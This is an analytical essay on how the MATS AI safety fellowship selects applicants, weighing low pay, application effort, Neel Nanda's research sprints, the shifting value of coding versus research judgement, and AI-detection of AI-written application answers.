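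### Pay and effort as tests of motive

A programme can also learn about applicants' motives by paying less than they could earn elsewhere. MATS intended its low pay to work this way. Suppose a machine learning student could earn $35,000 in an internship or $19,200 at MATS. If she chooses MATS, she gives up $15,800, so she presumably values something else about the programme at least that much.

An applicant who turns down a paid internship for a place at MATS may be doing it for the credential. If the place raises her chance of a job that pays $200,000 a year more by ten percentage points, it is worth $20,000 a year to her on average, and it makes financial sense for her to accept even if she doesn't care about safety at all. Her choice would have been better evidence that she cares about safety when MATS was obscure. This test also favors wealthier students, because a student with debts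 may care about the risk and still be unable to turn down the internship, though free housing and meals help.

The sacrifice is also getting smaller, unless industry pay has risen as fast as the stipends. MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for its 12-week summer 2026 programme and $19,200, or 28% more, for winter 2027, when the programme will be about the same length. For some applicants, joining was never a sacrifice. One person who got into the autumn 2026 cohort was interested in AI safety and wanted a faster way into the field than a master's degree, and dropped the degree after getting the offer. That applicant seems to have had both motives, as many people probably do.

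*My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports a total of 35–40 hours spent applying, including 20–25 hours on 14 answers for nine streams. Only two hours came before the first cut, so the process no longer deters many people from applying. The later stages had to be done in about a week, which is far easier for a student on holiday than for a parent with a full-time job. Someone who badly wants a prestigious program on their CV will also put in the hours.

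Lermen suggested that MATS's website could say that AI might kill everyone and that the programme exists to prevent this, which might put off people who mainly want to get into a doctorate or a well-paid job. MATS does tell applicants that it wants people who are "genuinely committed" to alignment and security. A blunter message would be easy to try, but an ambitious applicant could still apply.

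### Watching people do research

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, selects candidates for his own MATS stream. According to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he values clear writing, technical skill, scepticism, pragmatism, truth-seeking and good taste (choosing interesting problems and making good decisions). About 32 candidates join a five-week online programme, where they prepare part-time for three weeks and then do a two-week, full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda admits about eight to the main research phase, based largely on the sprint.

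A sprint lets Nanda see things an application form can't show, such as whether candidates drop a bad idea, check a surprising result or oversell a weak one. Overselling matters for preventing harm because exaggerated results can reassure people who should stay worried. But the 24 candidates who don't get through spend a combined 48 weeks on the sprint alone, though they also learn from it. When candidates work in pairs, it may also be hard to tell whose judgement was good.

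Nobody knows whether Nanda's method chooses better researchers than MATS's forms and tests do. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field reviewed 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship, and found that none had properly studied whether it worked. The specialist accepted that evaluation takes time away from building, but thought some retrospective studies would be cheap. Comparing Nanda's fellows with those of similar mentors who use the normal process might be one.

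### When AI does more of the research

Kidd expects the balance between skill and strategy to shift. MATS distinguishes "Iterators", who are best at running experiments, "Connectors", who turn theory into new lines of research, and "Amplifiers", who help teams grow. (Habryka doubts that these types are real.) In the exchange with Habryka, Kidd said that as AI replaces or assists Iterators, mentors might again value knowledge of high-level strategy. He also thought demand for Connectors might surge once AI agents could test more of their ideas. Lermen wrote around the same time that AI systems could already do much of the implementation in research.

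Coding speed would matter less in an entry test if AI did most of the coding. Suppose a project takes two weeks of planning and interpretation and eight weeks of coding. Someone who codes twice as fast finishes in six weeks instead of ten, a saving of 40%. If AI cuts the coding to one week, and the faster coder still needs only half that time, they finish in two and a half weeks instead of three, a saving of only 17%.

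Good judgement becomes more valuable over the same period. In a 50-week year, a researcher used to finish five projects and can now finish nearly 17. If one in five of her questions is worth asking, she goes from one useful project a year to about three. A colleague who chooses well twice as often goes from two to nearly seven, so the gap between them more than triples. Bad judgement also becomes more dangerous. If one project in 50 turns up something that others could misuse, a researcher will have to decide how to handle such a result about every three years instead of every ten.

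Technical skill is still useful. Somebody has to notice when an AI agent has written an experiment that doesn't test what it is supposed to, and a person who has never built an experiment may miss this. AI might also become better than most fellows at choosing questions, and a test of research taste would then go out of date as the coding tests did. The example shows only that speed at coding is losing value compared with whatever people still do themselves.

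MATS has moved partly in this direction. In summer 2026, about 394 applicants took a test of research taste, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. In the autumn 2026 version, applicants read a fictional scenario, came up with hypotheses and decided which follow-up experiments mattered most. For winter 2027, the programme has separate tracks for strategy and forecasting and for founders and field-builders. But the coding assessment for its empirical track is also longer than the autumn applicant's, which took about an hour and a half and included an AI assistant that the applicant called "frustratingly stupid". MATS may think that coding still matters a great deal, or that it takes longer to test now that everyone has an AI assistant.

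### Applications written by AI

AI makes all of these qualities harder to judge from written answers. For the summer 2026 round, MATS ran applicants' text through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote it. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer that the tool rated as very probably AI-generated. The share was about half for the technical governance questions, 22% where applicants explained their ranking of AI risks, and 7–12% for writing samples.

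The tool can be wrong, and it may flag people who wrote their own answers and used AI to correct their English, which would be unfair to applicants who speak English as a second language. Mentors' groups ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose explanation of the risks was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human. The analysis can't show whether this gap reflects a penalty for using AI or worse answers. Its author wanted MATS to tell applicants clearly which uses of AI it allows.

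AI-written answers do the most damage to tests of motive and understanding. A thoughtful paragraph about the danger of AI used to show that an applicant had spent at least an evening on the subject, but now anyone can produce one in a minute. Language models also score many answers, so an applicant could revise a draft until a similar model grades it highly. Meanwhile, essays have become more important to some decisions. The autumn 2026 applicant had the impression that an essay was the main reason for the interview with OpenAI's safety team, and advises others to propose original ideas in detail.

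Programmes could let applicants use AI for tasks where they would use it at work, such as coding, and judge the result. To find out what applicants themselves understand, programmes need to talk to them. The autumn applicant's interview lasted 25 minutes and covered a paper chosen the day before, and then the applicant's own research ideas. Twenty-five minutes is also enough to ask why AI might be dangerous and then challenge the answer. Interviewing all 804 people who reached the streams in summer 2026 for that long would have taken 335 hours. Interviewing only the 189 whom the streams ranked would have taken about 79 hours, or less than an hour for each of the programme's roughly 100 mentors.
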